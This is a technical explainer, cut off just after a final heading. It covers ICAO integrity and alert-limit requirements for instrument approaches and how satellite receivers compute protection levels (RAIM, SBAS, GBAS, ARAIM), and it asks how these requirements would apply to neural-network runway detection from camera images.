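# Applying instrument landing and satellite navigation integrity requirements to neural position estimates

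## Accuracy, integrity, continuity and alert limits for instrument approaches

In an instrument approach, the crew descends towards a runway using cockpit guidance instead of the view outside. In the instrument landing system (ILS), radio transmitters beside the runway mark out the path. With a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as GPS, an onboard receiver calculates the aircraft's position. More demanding GNSS approaches also require an augmentation system, which broadcasts corrections and error bounds from other satellites (SBAS) or from a station at the airport (GBAS).

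Cameras may become a further source of position estimates. Thys, Macabiau and colleagues, in *Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications*, point to radio interference near airports, which can cut off satellite signals, and to the gradual withdrawal of older ground aids. In the kind of system they study, software finds the runway in the image and calculates the aircraft's position from the published coordinates of the runway's landmarks. A neural network, a program that learns a task from examples, can find the runway. The safety limits that such a network would have to meet already exist, but were written for radio signals. The reference text is *Annex 10 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2018), the rulebook on radio navigation aids from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency.

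### One Category I approach

Category I (CAT I) is the least demanding class of precision approach. The aircraft joins the final segment about 7 nautical miles from the runway and descends through cloud for about 150 seconds, usually at an angle of 3 degrees. At the decision height, which may not be lower than 60 m (200 ft) above the runway threshold, the pilot must see the runway or its lights. If not, the crew climbs away in a missed approach. Category II has a decision height between 60 and 30 m. Category III has a decision height below 30 m or none at all, and an automatic system may fly the aircraft to the ground.

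Suppose the vertical guidance on this CAT I approach is wrong by 20 m. The cockpit needles stay centred because they show deviation from the misplaced path. The crew reads the decision altitude from a barometric altimeter, which does not share the error, so the aircraft reaches that altitude at the wrong point along the approach. On a 3-degree path, 20 m of height corresponds to about 380 m along the ground. If the aircraft is above the proper path, it comes out of the cloud 380 m too close to the runway. The Civil Aviation Authority of the Philippines' *Amendment to Philippine Civil Aviation Regulations*, which reproduces an earlier version of the international guidance, warns about errors in this direction in particular, because the crew may then attempt to land with an unusually high rate of descent.

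If an alert had come in time, the same error would have led only to a missed approach, which CAT I crews treat as a normal manoeuvre. Most of the terms below distinguish errors with an alert from errors without one.

### The terms

The accuracy requirement describes ordinary operation, in which the position error must stay within a stated number of metres with a probability of at least 95 per cent. ICAO bases the requirement on pilot acceptance, because it represents the errors that crews will typically experience. It applies to every sample, under the worst satellite geometry in which the system still counts as available. Satellite errors drift slowly, so an aircraft whose position error exceeds the stated value can in principle remain in that state for a whole approach, although ICAO expects this to happen much less often than one time in twenty.

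Integrity is the trust that a user can place in the information, and it includes the system's ability to warn in time. Two quantities make it precise. The alert limit is the largest position error that the operation tolerates without an alert, with separate values for the horizontal and vertical directions. The time-to-alert is the longest time allowed between the system going out of tolerance and the alert. A position that is wrong by more than the alert limit while the system reports that it can be used is hazardously misleading information (HMI). Integrity risk is the probability that this happens and that no alert follows within the time-to-alert. *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* (2026) sets out the requirement for one specified operation, in effect, as:

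P(position reported as available, *and* error beyond the alert limit, *and* no effective warning within the time-to-alert) ≤ allowed integrity risk

All three conditions must hold at once. An enormous error with a prompt alert therefore adds nothing to the integrity risk.

Continuity risk is the probability that a service available at the start of an operation fails during it, and false alarms contribute to this risk as much as real breakdowns do. Improving integrity can therefore reduce continuity, because a monitor with a tighter threshold catches more wrong positions but also raises more false alarms. Designers of satellite receivers start from the continuity requirement and work out how many false alarms it allows. *Advanced Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring* (2024) derives the total false-alert probability directly from that requirement.

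Availability is the share of time that the system delivers usable guidance. Outages the provider predicted and announced reduce availability but do not count as continuity failures, because no crew starts an approach relying on the service.

An aircraft cannot observe its own position error, so a satellite receiver computes a protection level, a bound that the error may exceed only with a probability no greater than the allowed integrity risk. The receiver compares the protection level with the alert limit, and the system is usable as long as the protection level is lower. The next section gives the formulas.

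On a good approach with a vertical alert limit of 35 m, for example, the true error is 3 m and the protection level is 20 m. The error is below the protection level, which is below the limit, so the crew continues. If the satellite geometry gets worse, the protection level may rise to 38 m while the error stays at 3 m. The system must then give up the approach, even though nothing dangerous has happened and the protection level still bounds the error. *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons* (2026) treats a protection level at or above the alert limit as valid, but the service as unavailable.

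If the protection level stays at 20 m but the error grows to 25 m, the bound has failed. The error is still within the alert limit, so the information is misleading but not hazardous. At 40 m, the error exceeds both the protection level and the alert limit while the receiver still reports 20 m and "usable", which is hazardously misleading information (HMI). Engineers plot these cases in a Stanford diagram, which *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026) uses to relate the protection level and the alert limit to availability. In flight, the crew knows only the protection level and the alert limit, so it can't tell a 3 m error from a 40 m one. Safety therefore depends on how well the designer justified the bound.

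### Values for satellite navigation

ICAO sets the following values for satellite guidance. A non-precision approach has no vertical guidance from the satellites. APV-I and APV-II are two levels of approach with vertical guidance, but both do not meet CAT I requirements. ICAO writes integrity and continuity as probabilities of success, such as 1 – 2×10⁻⁷; the table shows the corresponding risks.

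| | Non-precision approach | APV-I | APV-II | CAT I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal accuracy (95%) | 220 m | 16 m | 16 m | 16 m |
| Vertical accuracy (95%) | none | 20 m | 8 m | 6 to 4 m |
| Horizontal alert limit | 556 m | 40 m | 40 m | 40 m |
| Vertical alert limit | none | 50 m | 20 m | 35 to 10 m |
| Integrity risk | 1×10⁻⁷ per hour | 2×10⁻⁷ per approach | 2×10⁻⁷ per approach | 2×10⁻⁷ per approach |
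| Time-to-alert | 10 s | 10 s | 6 s | 6 s |
| Continuity risk | 1×10⁻⁴ to 1×10⁻⁸ per hour | 8×10⁻⁶ per 15 s | 8×10⁻⁶ per 15 s | 8×10⁻⁶ per 15 s |
| Availability | 0.99 to 0.99999 | 0.99 to 0.99999 | 0.99 to 0.99999 | 0.99 to 0.99999 |

These values are from the seventh edition with Amendment 92, applicable from November 2020. Amendment 95, applicable from 26 November 2026, changes terminology but not the performance values. According to *Adoption of Amendment 95 to Annex 10, Vol I* (2026), from Fiji's civil aviation authority (CAAF), the amendment changes the definitions of area navigation, navigation specification and performance-based navigation, and replaces the abbreviation "RNAV" with "area navigation" in the guidance on satellite approaches.

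The table has no column for Category II or III because ICAO has not defined position accuracy for satellite approaches below Category I minima. For those operations, GBAS must meet the Category I values and additional requirements on the individual satellite range measurements, which the manufacturer combines with the landing performance of a particular aeroplane. The developer of a camera system therefore cannot take a Category III alert limit in metres directly from these requirements.

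The CAT I vertical alert limit ranges from 10 m to 35 m because the two values were derived differently. ICAO derived the 10 m value from the performance of ILS monitors at a height of 60 m. A satellite system that keeps to 10 m is no worse than a faulty ILS, and ICAO requires no further analysis of its errors. The 35 m value is based on obstacle clearance. Analysts assumed a constant vertical error of 35 m and a decision altitude from an independent barometric altimeter, and found that the aircraft would still clear the obstacles on the approach and the missed approach. That analysis did not cover the landing, so anyone who uses a limit above 10 m must also show that the errors are small enough for the pilot to land from where the guidance leads.

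ICAO sorts vertical errors by their consequences for the landing. With an error of up to 4 m, the approach is as good as a CAT I ILS approach. Between 4 and 10 m, the crew can expect either a safe landing or a go-around. Between 10 and 15 m, touchdown performance may suffer and the crew's workload may rise. Beyond 15 m, the safety margin shrinks significantly in some configurations. The evidence for the 15 m boundary is rather thin. The Civil Aviation Authority of the Philippines retains the older explanation, which bases it on "limited operational trials" and operational expertise.

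From these bands come the criteria that engineers associate with LPV-200, an SBAS approach with vertical guidance down to a decision height of 200 ft. ICAO presents them as one acceptable means of managing the risk in the visual segment:

- with no fault present, the vertical error stays below 4 m with 95 per cent probability;
- with no fault present, it exceeds 10 m with a probability below 10⁻⁷ per approach, at each location where the operation is to take place;
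- under system failure conditions, the probability of an error above 15 m is below 10⁻⁵.

The last figure is the chance that a fault occurs and the monitors miss it. ICAO notes that a single fault is usually likely enough to require a monitor. The fault-free criteria must hold in every environmental and operational condition in which the provider declares the service available, not only on average.

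A system can comfortably meet the 95 per cent accuracy requirement and still miss the integrity requirement by orders of magnitude. Suppose the vertical error follows a Gaussian distribution with zero mean and just meets the 4 m accuracy requirement. Its standard deviation is then 4/1.96, or about 2.04 m, so 10 m is 4.9 standard deviations from the mean. A Gaussian error exceeds that distance about once in a million samples, ten times more often than the 10⁻⁷ criterion permits. Real errors often have heavier tails than a Gaussian, in which case they exceed 10 m even more often.

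### How ILS differs

An ILS has two main transmitters, a localizer for left-right guidance and a glide path transmitter for up-down guidance. Each radiates a pattern with tones at 90 Hz and 150 Hz, and the receiver compares how strongly the two tones modulate the signal. Equal strength means the aircraft is on the path, and the receiver turns any difference into a needle deflection. The receiver does not compute a protection level because ground equipment is responsible for detecting bad guidance.

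In an instrument landing system (ILS), monitors sample the radiated signal and must shut it off when it leaves its tolerances. For a Category I localizer, ICAO requires action when the course line shifts more than 10.5 m from the runway centre line, measured at a reference point above the threshold. The limit is 7.5 m for Category II and 6 m for Category III. Out-of-tolerance localizer radiation may last no longer than 10 seconds in Category I, 5 seconds in Category II and 2 seconds in Category III. For the glide path, the maximum is 2 seconds in Categories II and III and 6 seconds in Category I, the same as the satellite time-to-alert for Category I.

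Integrity for ILS is accordingly the probability of *not radiating false guidance signals* in any one landing. ICAO grades localizers and glide paths by levels. Level 1 covers equipment that has not demonstrated Level 2 performance, and the higher levels carry these risks:

| Level | False guidance, localizer and glide path each | Loss of localizer signal | Loss of glide path signal |
|---|---|---|---|
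| 2 | 1×10⁻⁷ per landing | 4×10⁻⁶ in 15 s | 4×10⁻⁶ in 15 s |
| 3 | 0.5×10⁻⁹ per landing | 2×10⁻⁶ in 15 s | 2×10⁻⁶ in 15 s |
| 4 | 0.5×10⁻⁹ per landing | 2×10⁻⁶ in 30 s | 2×10⁻⁶ in 15 s |

Category II and III operations rely on Levels 3 and 4, at which each transmitter may radiate false guidance once in two billion landings (0.5×10⁻⁹), and the pair together once in a billion. Adding the risks of two Level 2 transmitters likewise gives an integrity risk of 2×10⁻⁷ per landing and a continuity risk of 8×10⁻⁶ in 15 seconds, which are the CAT I values in the satellite table. ICAO states that it chose the satellite integrity requirements to be consistent with ILS.

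False guidance reaches an aircraft only if the transmitter goes wrong and the monitor fails to notice or to act. ICAO gives a formula for the probability of this coincidence. When technicians check transmitter and monitor at the same interval of T hours, it reads

P = T² / (α₁ α₂ M₁ M₂)

where M₁ and M₂ are the mean times between failures of the transmitter and the monitor, and 1/α₁ and 1/α₂ are the fractions of those failures that are dangerous. Take round numbers purely for illustration: 10,000 hours for both M₁ and M₂, and one dangerous failure in ten. P is then T² × 10⁻¹⁰. Checks every 32 hours or so achieve 10⁻⁷, and 0.5×10⁻⁹ would need a check about every two hours, or else better equipment. The risk depends on how long a dead monitor can go unnoticed.

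ICAO states that only rigorous design analysis can predict the integrity level of an ILS, because the observation period needed to confirm it would be unacceptably long. The analysis works because the failure rates of the parts are measurable and because a transmitter and its monitor can fail independently. However, the risk tree from which ICAO derives requirements for landing guidance "assumes no equipment design errors". This is a modest assumption for a radio transmitter, given decades of experience with the design, but it leaves out much of the problem for a neural network. A network can mistake a taxiway for the runway without any component failing, and it will make the same mistake whenever it receives the same image.

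### Where the CAT I numbers come from

The navigation requirements follow from a target level of safety, which is the accepted probability of an accident. Thys and colleagues lay out the steps for CAT I, using an earlier allocation framework for SBAS approaches. They start from 10⁻⁸ accidents per approach, with a standard approach duration of 150 seconds, and assume about ten incidents for every accident, which allows 10⁻⁷ incidents per approach. They split this total equally between integrity failures and continuity failures, allowing 5×10⁻⁸ for each.

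The crew comes in next. Not every failure of the guidance becomes an incident, because pilots notice and recover. Operational analyses put the reduction at a factor of 7 for integrity and 2,000 for continuity, so the navigation system may fail that many times more often than the incident budget alone would allow:

- integrity: 5×10⁻⁸ × 7 = 3.5×10⁻⁷ per approach
- continuity: 5×10⁻⁸ × 2,000 = 10⁻⁴ per approach

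The large difference between the two factors makes sense because a pilot who loses guidance knows it at once and can often continue by eye or climb away, whereas a pilot with false guidance must first discover that it is false. The second significant figure in 3.5×10⁻⁷ deserves little weight, because the ten incidents per accident and the equal split are round assumptions and the result is directly proportional to both.

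ICAO gives a Category III example for the microwave landing system, a radio aid similar in purpose to ILS. The example limits the probability of losing an aircraft through failure of the external guidance to 3×10⁻⁹. The azimuth and elevation transmitters each have an integrity risk of 0.5×10⁻⁹, and the example assumes that the pilot never detects false guidance, so the combined 10⁻⁹ counts entirely as aircraft losses. A loss of signal has a probability of 4×10⁻⁶, and pilots fail to recover from it in one case out of 4,000, which adds another 10⁻⁹. The total of 2×10⁻⁹ is within the limit.

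Without the crew factor of 7 and the incident factor of 10, the CAT I integrity figure would drop from 3.5×10⁻⁷ to 5×10⁻⁹, within an order of magnitude of the Category III value. Much of the apparent leniency of CAT I is therefore credit for a pilot who can see out of the window that something is wrong. Analysts estimated that credit for radio guidance, which fails for reasons unrelated to the pilot's view. A camera views the runway through the same haze as the pilot, so the factor of 7 may not apply unchanged.

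### Units, and what the figures leave out

The requirements use four different units, and comparing them without conversion leads to mistakes. A 150-second approach lasts one twenty-fourth of an hour, so 2×10⁻⁷ per approach equals 4.8×10⁻⁶ per hour of approach flying. That is 48 times looser than the 1×10⁻⁷ per hour for a non-precision approach, although the 150-second approach is the more delicate operation. ICAO partly explains the difference. For a single aircraft, 10⁻⁵ per hour would be enough in the phases of flight up to and including the non-precision approach, but the stricter figure applies to the satellite signal because one failure can mislead many aircraft over a large area at once. A camera guides only the aircraft that carries it, but a flaw in the network would be present in every aircraft with the same software, so it is not obvious which figure is the right model.

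None of the requirements is defined per image. A camera taking ten images a second produces 1,500 in one approach. If errors in successive images were independent and a single bad image were enough to mislead the aircraft, each image could contribute only about 1.3×10⁻¹⁰ to the integrity risk. If the errors persisted through the whole approach, the full 2×10⁻⁷ would apply to the sequence as one event. A per-image claim therefore can't be compared with the table unless it comes with a statement of how errors are correlated between images.

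Even specialists describe the 15-second unit for continuity differently. Thys and colleagues describe the requirement as covering only the last 15 seconds of the approach, while ICAO describes an average risk over time, normalised to an exposure of 15 seconds. By ICAO's definition, an approach contains ten such periods, so 8×10⁻⁶ per 15 seconds becomes 8×10⁻⁵ per approach. Thys and colleagues use the same per-approach figure for the part of the continuity risk that arises outside the aircraft, so the disagreement is more about wording than about the risk budget.

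The integrity requirement applies to each landing, so a provider may not offset a dangerous approach in low sun against safe ones at noon, although it may average continuity over good and bad hours. ICAO holds that the crew should not fly an approach whose integrity risk is known to exceed the requirement.

The satellite table covers only the signal in space, meaning the guidance as it arrives at the aircraft from satellites and augmentation stations. Under the Grenada Parliament's *Civil Aviation (Radio Navigational Aids) Regulations* (2025), which put the rule into national law, the satellite system elements and a fault-free receiver must together meet the requirements. A fault-free receiver has normal measurement noise and a normal delay in raising an alert, but it never fails. Hardware faults, software errors and power failures on board are therefore not counted in the 2×10⁻⁷ allowed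 for the signal in space. In the allocation that Thys and colleagues use, the aircraft equipment has a separate integrity budget of 10⁻⁷ per approach. The two add up to 3×10⁻⁷, which is within the total of 3.5×10⁻⁷.

For satellite navigation, the boundary between the shares is the antenna. The provider is responsible for the signal that arrives there, and the manufacturer for what happens afterwards. A runway transmits no guidance signal, and no provider guarantees how it looks. The neural network that interprets the runway image is part of the equipment on board. An analyst who assumed a "fault-free" network, by analogy with the receiver, would exclude the failure that most needs to be quantified.

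## How satellite navigation receivers compute protection levels

A satellite receiver measures how long signals from several satellites take to arrive and converts those times into distances, or ranges. The receiver's own clock is slightly off, which shifts all the ranges by the same amount, so the receiver solves for four unknowns: three coordinates and the clock error. This requires four satellites. A fifth lets the receiver check whether the additional range agrees with the position computed from the first four.

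In *Phase II of the GNSS Evolutionary Architecture Study* (2010), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes two ways of finding a faulty satellite. In receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), the receiver compares each satellite with the consensus of the others. Satellite-based and ground-based augmentation systems (SBAS and GBAS) compare the satellite signals with a known truth, using reference receivers at surveyed positions. The two methods therefore use different protection level formulas.

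### From ranges to a position

The receiver starts from a rough position and calculates what the ranges would be there. The differences between measured and calculated ranges follow a linear model:

z = Hx + v + f

Here z holds the differences, each divided by its standard deviation, and x holds the corrections to the position and the clock. H describes the geometry, with one row per satellite. The noise v has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and f is the fault, which is zero for every healthy satellite. The least-squares solution is

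x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz

Each coordinate of the solution is a weighted sum of the measurements. For the height, the weight sᵢ is the height error, in metres, that one metre of range error on satellite i would cause. The weights depend on where the satellites are and how noisy each measurement is, but not on the errors themselves, so a receiver can bound its position error without knowing the actual errors.

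As an example, suppose eight satellites are in view. Three are 60 degrees above the horizon and five are 20 degrees above it, with each group evenly spaced around the compass. Every range has a standard deviation of 1 m. Real satellites are never spaced this evenly, and low ones have noisier signals, but these assumptions keep the arithmetic simple and give results of a realistic size. The standard deviation of the height, σ₀, is then 1.39 m.

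### The residual test

To look for a fault, the receiver puts its solution back into the model and calculates what is left over:

r = z − Hx̂

Least squares splits a measurement fault into two parts. The first looks the same as a change of position, so it enters the solution and shifts the estimated position without the receiver detecting it. The receiver can detect only the second part, which matches no change of position and stays in the residual r.

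Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) restate the RAIM derivation in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* before adapting it to runway images. They note that the protection level would be infinite without some restriction on the faults, because a suitable combination of errors on several satellites can imitate any change of position. RAIM therefore uses a list of fault hypotheses, each with one faulty satellite in the simplest case.

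The designer first chooses the alarm threshold τ so that noise alone pushes the length of r above it no more often than the continuity budget allows. Without a fault, the squared length of r follows a chi-squared distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of measurements minus the number of unknowns, which is 8 − 4 = 4 in the example. If the allowed false alarm probability is 4×10⁻⁶, half of the CAT I continuity figure, τ is 5.52.

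The receiver then computes each satellite's slope, which is the height error that a fault on that satellite causes divided by the length of the residual it leaves. If the slope is steep, a fault can cause a large height error and still be hard to detect.

| | Satellites at 60° | Satellites at 20° |
|---|---|---|
| Height error from a 1 m range fault | 0.64 m | 0.38 m |
| Residual from a 1 m range fault | 0.75 | 0.68 |
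| Slope | 0.84 | 0.56 |

The three high satellites have the steepest slope, so they determine the result.

The third step is to find the largest fault that the test is likely to miss. Suppose the integrity budget for the height is 10⁻⁷, split equally between noise and faults, and each satellite has a 10⁻⁵ probability of being faulty. The probability that some satellite is faulty is then about 8×10⁻⁵, so the test can miss a fault with a probability of 5×10⁻⁸ / 8×10⁻⁵, or about 6 in 10,000, without exceeding the fault budget. When a fault is present, the squared residual follows a non-central chi-squared distribution, which shifts higher as the fault grows. The missed-detection probability falls to 6 in 10,000 when the fault contributes a residual of λ = 8.53. On a high satellite, that corresponds to a range fault of 11.3 m and a height error of 7.2 m. The test would miss a larger fault less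 often than the budget allows, and a smaller fault would cause a smaller height error.

The protection level adds a margin for noise:

VPL = (steepest slope) × λ + k × σ₀ = 0.84 × 8.53 + 5.45 × 1.39 ≈ 14.8 m

With the multiplier k = 5.45, the two tails of a Gaussian contain a combined probability of 5×10⁻⁸. An older version of the formula included only the first term and gave protection levels that were too small, because noise can add to the error caused by the fault.

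Whether the test can detect a fault depends on where the satellites are as well as how many are in view. Joerger and Pervan (2016), in *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi-Squared ARAIM*, give the usual minimum for one constellation as five satellites to detect a single fault and six to exclude it. Yet six are not enough if one is directly overhead and the other five are at an elevation of 20 degrees. The standard deviation of the height is still a respectable 1.66 m, but the receiver relies on the overhead satellite alone to separate height from clock error. A 20 m fault on that satellite moves the height estimate by 30 m and shifts the clock estimate to match. All six ranges still agree perfectly, so the slope and the protection level are both infinite.

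### Solution separation

The receiver can also test the positions directly by comparing the position calculated from all the satellites with one calculated without satellite i. If satellite i is faulty, the error in the second position is only noise, and the distance between the two positions shows how far the fault has moved the first. Without a fault, the variance of the vertical separation is σᵢ² − σ₀², where σ₀ and σᵢ are the standard deviations of the height calculated with all the satellites and without satellite i.

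In the example, removing a high satellite raises the standard deviation from 1.39 m to 1.63 m, and the separation has a standard deviation of 0.84 m. With the same false-alarm budget divided among eight tests, the threshold is 5.03 times that last standard deviation, or 4.2 m. If satellite i is faulty and no alarm sounds, the height error cannot exceed 4.2 m plus the noise in the position computed without that satellite.

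The separation has the same value, 0.84, as the slope in the residual test. For single faults, both methods use the same geometry but raise the alarm under different conditions. Joerger and Pervan illustrate this with three measurements of one quantity, whose disagreement has two dimensions and so can be drawn as a point in a plane. The residual test raises an alarm when the point leaves a circle. Solution separation raises one when the point leaves a hexagon whose sides are perpendicular to the directions in which single faults move the point. In *Integrity Risk Minimisation in RAIM Part 1*, Joerger, Stevanovic and colleagues give examples in which the best boundary lies between the circle and the hexagon and changes with the alert limit.

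After an alarm, the receiver may try to drop the faulty satellite and continue navigating. Joerger and Pervan show that this reduces the continuity risk but raises the integrity risk, because the receiver may drop the wrong satellite.

### SBAS: one multiplier and a guarantee from the ground

An SBAS operator runs a continental network of reference receivers. The network calculates corrections for each satellite and broadcasts them with variances that bound the remaining errors. The receiver projects these variances through the geometry and multiplies the result by a constant:

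VPL = 5.33 × √(Σ sᵢ² σᵢ²)

Each σᵢ² is the sum of four variances. Two come from the broadcast, one for the corrected satellite orbit and clock and one for the delay in the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper atmosphere. The other two come from standard models of the lower atmosphere and of receiver noise. The factor 5.33 leaves a combined probability of 10⁻⁷ in the two tails of a Gaussian. In the example, the protection level is 5.33 × 1.39 = 7.4 m, half of the RAIM value.

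The formula has no terms for faults, prior probabilities or residuals. It is valid only if the ground network catches every dangerous satellite fault within the time-to-alert and broadcasts variances large enough to cover whatever it misses. A Gaussian with these variances must also overbound the real errors, meaning that its tails are at least as heavy as those of the actual distribution. The receiver cannot verify these conditions, but it no longer needs redundant measurements to find faults. For the six satellites above, where RAIM fails, the SBAS protection level is 8.9 m.

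### GBAS for Category I: one reference receiver may be wrong

A GBAS station averages the corrections from up to four reference receivers, so one faulty receiver corrupts the corrections for every aircraft on approach. The airborne receiver therefore calculates one protection level assuming that all the reference receivers are working and another assuming that one is faulty, and it uses the larger.

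The first hypothesis, H0, is that all reference receivers work. The formula is the same as for SBAS but with a slightly different multiplier, 5.81 for three reference receivers. With the example's geometry and noise, the protection level is 8.1 m.

Under the second, H1, reference receiver j is faulty:

VPLⱼ = |Σ sᵢ Bᵢⱼ| + 2.90 × σ(H1)

Bᵢⱼ is the difference between the average correction for satellite i and the average without receiver j, and σ(H1) is the standard deviation of the height with one reference receiver fewer. The B-values apply the idea of solution separation on the ground. The station measures how much one receiver shifts the average, and the aircraft converts that shift into metres of height. The multiplier is half as large as under H0 because a reference receiver fault is rare, which provides part of the low probability that the budget requires. If leaving out one receiver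 changed every correction by 0.3 m in the least favourable direction, H1 would give a little over 5 m, so the larger H0 value of 8.1 m would still apply.

The station broadcasts the B-values with the corrections. According to the Civil Aviation Authority of the Philippines, each index must stay tied to the same physical receiver. The station may reassign an index only to a receiver that it has not used for transmissions in the last five minutes. Otherwise an aircraft could attribute one receiver's error to another.

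Neither hypothesis covers a faulty satellite. As with SBAS, monitors on the ground must catch those faults before they matter.

### GBAS for Category III: limits on the monitor

A protection level is poorly suited to automatic landing. Whether a 5 m height error is dangerous depends on the autopilot, the wind and the length of the touchdown zone, and the ground station has no information about the aircraft. ICAO (2018) circulated an amendment intended to let GBAS support Category II and III operations through a new service, GAST-D (GBAS approach service type D).

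Annex 10 limits the missed-detection probability of the ground monitors as a function of the range error E. The limit applies to the corrected range, smoothed over 30 seconds, at the landing threshold:

| Range error E | Highest permitted missed-detection probability |
|---|---|
| below 0.75 m | 1 (no detection required) |
| 0.75 to 2.7 m | 10^(1.92 − 2.56 E) |
| above 2.7 m | 10⁻⁵ |

The monitor may miss about 23 per cent of faults that cause a 1 m error, and about 6 in 10,000 of those that cause a 2 m error. A second limit also depends on the prior probability of a fault. For errors above 1.6 m that the station does not flag within 1.5 seconds, the missed-detection probability multiplied by the prior must stay below 10⁻⁹ in any landing. If a satellite fault had a prior of 4×10⁻⁷ per landing, the monitor could miss at most 0.25 per cent of faults just above 1.6 m, compared with 0.67 per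 cent under the table alone. Ionospheric gradients have a separate limit.

The aircraft manufacturer first converts range errors into position errors. The avionics reject satellite geometries with large vertical weights, which limits the height error that a given range error can cause. If the largest permitted weight were 4, a range error of 1.6 m would cause a height error of at most 6.4 m. On a 3-degree path, a height error of 6.4 m would move the aiming point by about 120 m along the runway. The manufacturer then simulates many landings with this error, along with wind, normal navigation noise and autopilot behaviour, and records where the wheels touch down.

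The results must meet two criteria. First, for every size of error, the probability of touching down outside the safe zone, multiplied by the permitted missed-detection probability, must not exceed 10⁻⁵. For errors above 2.7 m, the monitor alone meets this criterion, even if every such landing were outside the safe zone. Second, any fault more likely than 10⁻⁹ per landing must still end in a safe landing. Because of the second limit on the monitor, the manufacturer has to show this only for range errors up to 1.6 m.

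### ARAIM: a sum over fault modes

RAIM has supported lateral navigation since 1993, but not vertical guidance. Advanced RAIM (ARAIM) is meant to provide it worldwide, with two frequencies and several constellations and without the geostationary satellites of SBAS. A working group of US and European agencies published the reference algorithm in EU-U.S. Working Group C ARAIM Technical Subgroup's *Milestone 3 Report* (2016). The receiver runs a solution separation test for every fault mode on its list. If all the tests pass, it solves this equation for the vertical protection level:

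2Q((VPL − b₀)/σ₀) + Σ pₖ Q((VPL − Tₖ − bₖ)/σₖ) = integrity budget

Q(u) is the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds u. The first term is the risk when no fault is present. Each further term is the risk that fault mode k, with prior probability pₖ, is present, goes undetected by the test with threshold Tₖ, and puts the height error beyond the protection level. The constants b₀ and bₖ allow for small biases even in healthy signals. The algorithm also reduces the budget by the total probability of the fault combinations it doesn't test.

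For the eight satellites, with the same budgets and priors as before and no biases, the ARAIM equation gives a protection level of 8.7 m, compared with 14.8 m from the residual-based formula. Most of the difference comes from how the two methods combine faults and noise. The residual-based formula adds the worst fault that could be missed to a noise error of 5.45 standard deviations, as if both had to occur together. ARAIM accounts for the rarity of the fault, so for a fault with a probability of 10⁻⁵, it needs to allow for only 2.7 standard deviations of noise to stay within the risk budget. If each range may carry a bias of up to 0.75 m, the value the working group used in its simulations, the protection level rises to 11.5 m.

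The priors also determine how many simultaneous faults the receiver has to consider. If each of eight satellites has a fault probability of 10⁻⁵, the probability that two are faulty is about 3×10⁻⁹, small enough to subtract from the budget. At 10⁻³ each, it would be about 3×10⁻⁵, hundreds of times the whole budget, so the receiver would need a test for every pair and enough satellites to compute a position without any two of them. The working group's example has 18 satellites in two constellations. Each satellite and each constellation has a fault probability of 10⁻⁴, and the receiver must monitor 20 single and 190 double fault modes.

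EU-U.S. Working Group C ARAIM Technical Subgroup's *WG-C Advanced RAIM Technical Subgroup Reference Airborne Algorithm Description Document* (2019) notes that a protection level below 35 m ensures that the other vertical LPV-200 criteria are met with the US SBAS, but not with ARAIM. ARAIM receivers therefore have to check them separately. The standard deviation of the height must not exceed 1.87 m, so that 5.33 standard deviations stay within 10 m. For faults with a prior of 10⁻⁵ or more, the separation thresholds must stay below 15 m. The example passes both checks, with a standard deviation of 1.39 m and a separation threshold of 4.2 m.

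The original equation applies to a single instant, but the requirement covers a 150-second approach. *Baseline Advanced RAIM User Algorithm* (Blanch, Walter and colleagues, 2022) corrects for this by counting up to 25 separate occasions on which the information could become hazardous, given a time-to-alert of 6 seconds. In the example, making the allowed risk at each instant 25 times smaller raises the protection level from 8.7 m to only 10.2 m (without biases). The increase is small because the tail of a Gaussian falls steeply, and it would be larger if the real errors had heavier tails.

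### The integrity support message

The receiver gets the prior fault probabilities and error bounds from an integrity support message. *Determination of Fault Probabilities for ARAIM* (2019) lists four safety-critical parameters: the probability of a satellite fault, the probability of a constellation-wide fault, a bound on the random range error, and a bound on the bias.

Blanch and colleagues calculate the prior probability that a satellite is faulty by multiplying the fault rate by the mean duration of a fault. One fault per 100,000 hours with a mean duration of one hour gives a prior of 10⁻⁵. The prior depends on the operators' procedures as well as the satellite, so it would be six times higher for the same hardware if the operators needed six hours to remove the satellite from service.

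The EU-U.S. Working Group C ARAIM Technical Subgroup's *Milestone 2 Report* (2015) considers different intervals for sending updates to aircraft. Horizontal guidance would need only occasional messages. For vertical guidance, a monthly message would be enough if the constellation operators committed to sufficiently accurate signals. Otherwise, a ground system could replace the satellites' own orbit and clock data every hour, but every aircraft would then need a new message within an hour of its approach.

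### What every method needs

RAIM, SBAS, GBAS and ARAIM all depend on a bounded nominal error, a list of faults with prior probabilities, redundancy, and a source that keeps these values valid over time.

The bound on the nominal error has to be a commitment, so good past performance is not enough. In 2015 the working group found that GPS ranges were accurate to about 1 m or better, which would have been enough for LPV-200. But the smallest error bound the satellites could broadcast was 2.4 m, which was too large for ARAIM to support LPV-200.

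The first RAIM receivers had a satellite fault rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour built into their software and treated the failure of a whole constellation as negligible. According to the *Milestone 3 Report*, no historical observations supported these assumptions when the aviation community implicitly accepted them. The satellite fault rate later turned out to be about right. The FAA counted roughly three major GPS service faults a year, which for 30 satellites is 1.1×10⁻⁵ per satellite-hour. The assumption about constellations is harder to defend in general, because most of the satellites in Russia's GLONASS constellation failed together in April 2014. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues state that neural networks that locate runway corners have no calibrated fault model comparable to the one for satellites. They assume independent faults with a common probability and leave measuring that probability to future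 work.

Where designers place the integrity check determines what must be redundant. RAIM needs extra satellites. The FAA estimated in 2010 that lateral guidance on approach required about 28 GPS satellites, while the US government guaranteed civil users only 21 healthy ones with a probability of 0.98. SBAS and GBAS need several reference receivers on the ground.

Finally, the values that receivers use to compute protection levels need ongoing checks. Under the plan for ARAIM described in *Advanced RAIM* (Berz, 2026), one organisation per constellation will analyse data from a worldwide network of reference stations and update the integrity data monthly, under the oversight of aviation authorities. Horizontal service is due to begin around 2026, using default values from the operators' published commitments. Vertical service is due to follow around 2030, after receivers in operation have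 collected enough data to validate its requirements.

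## How an error in pixels becomes an error in aircraft position

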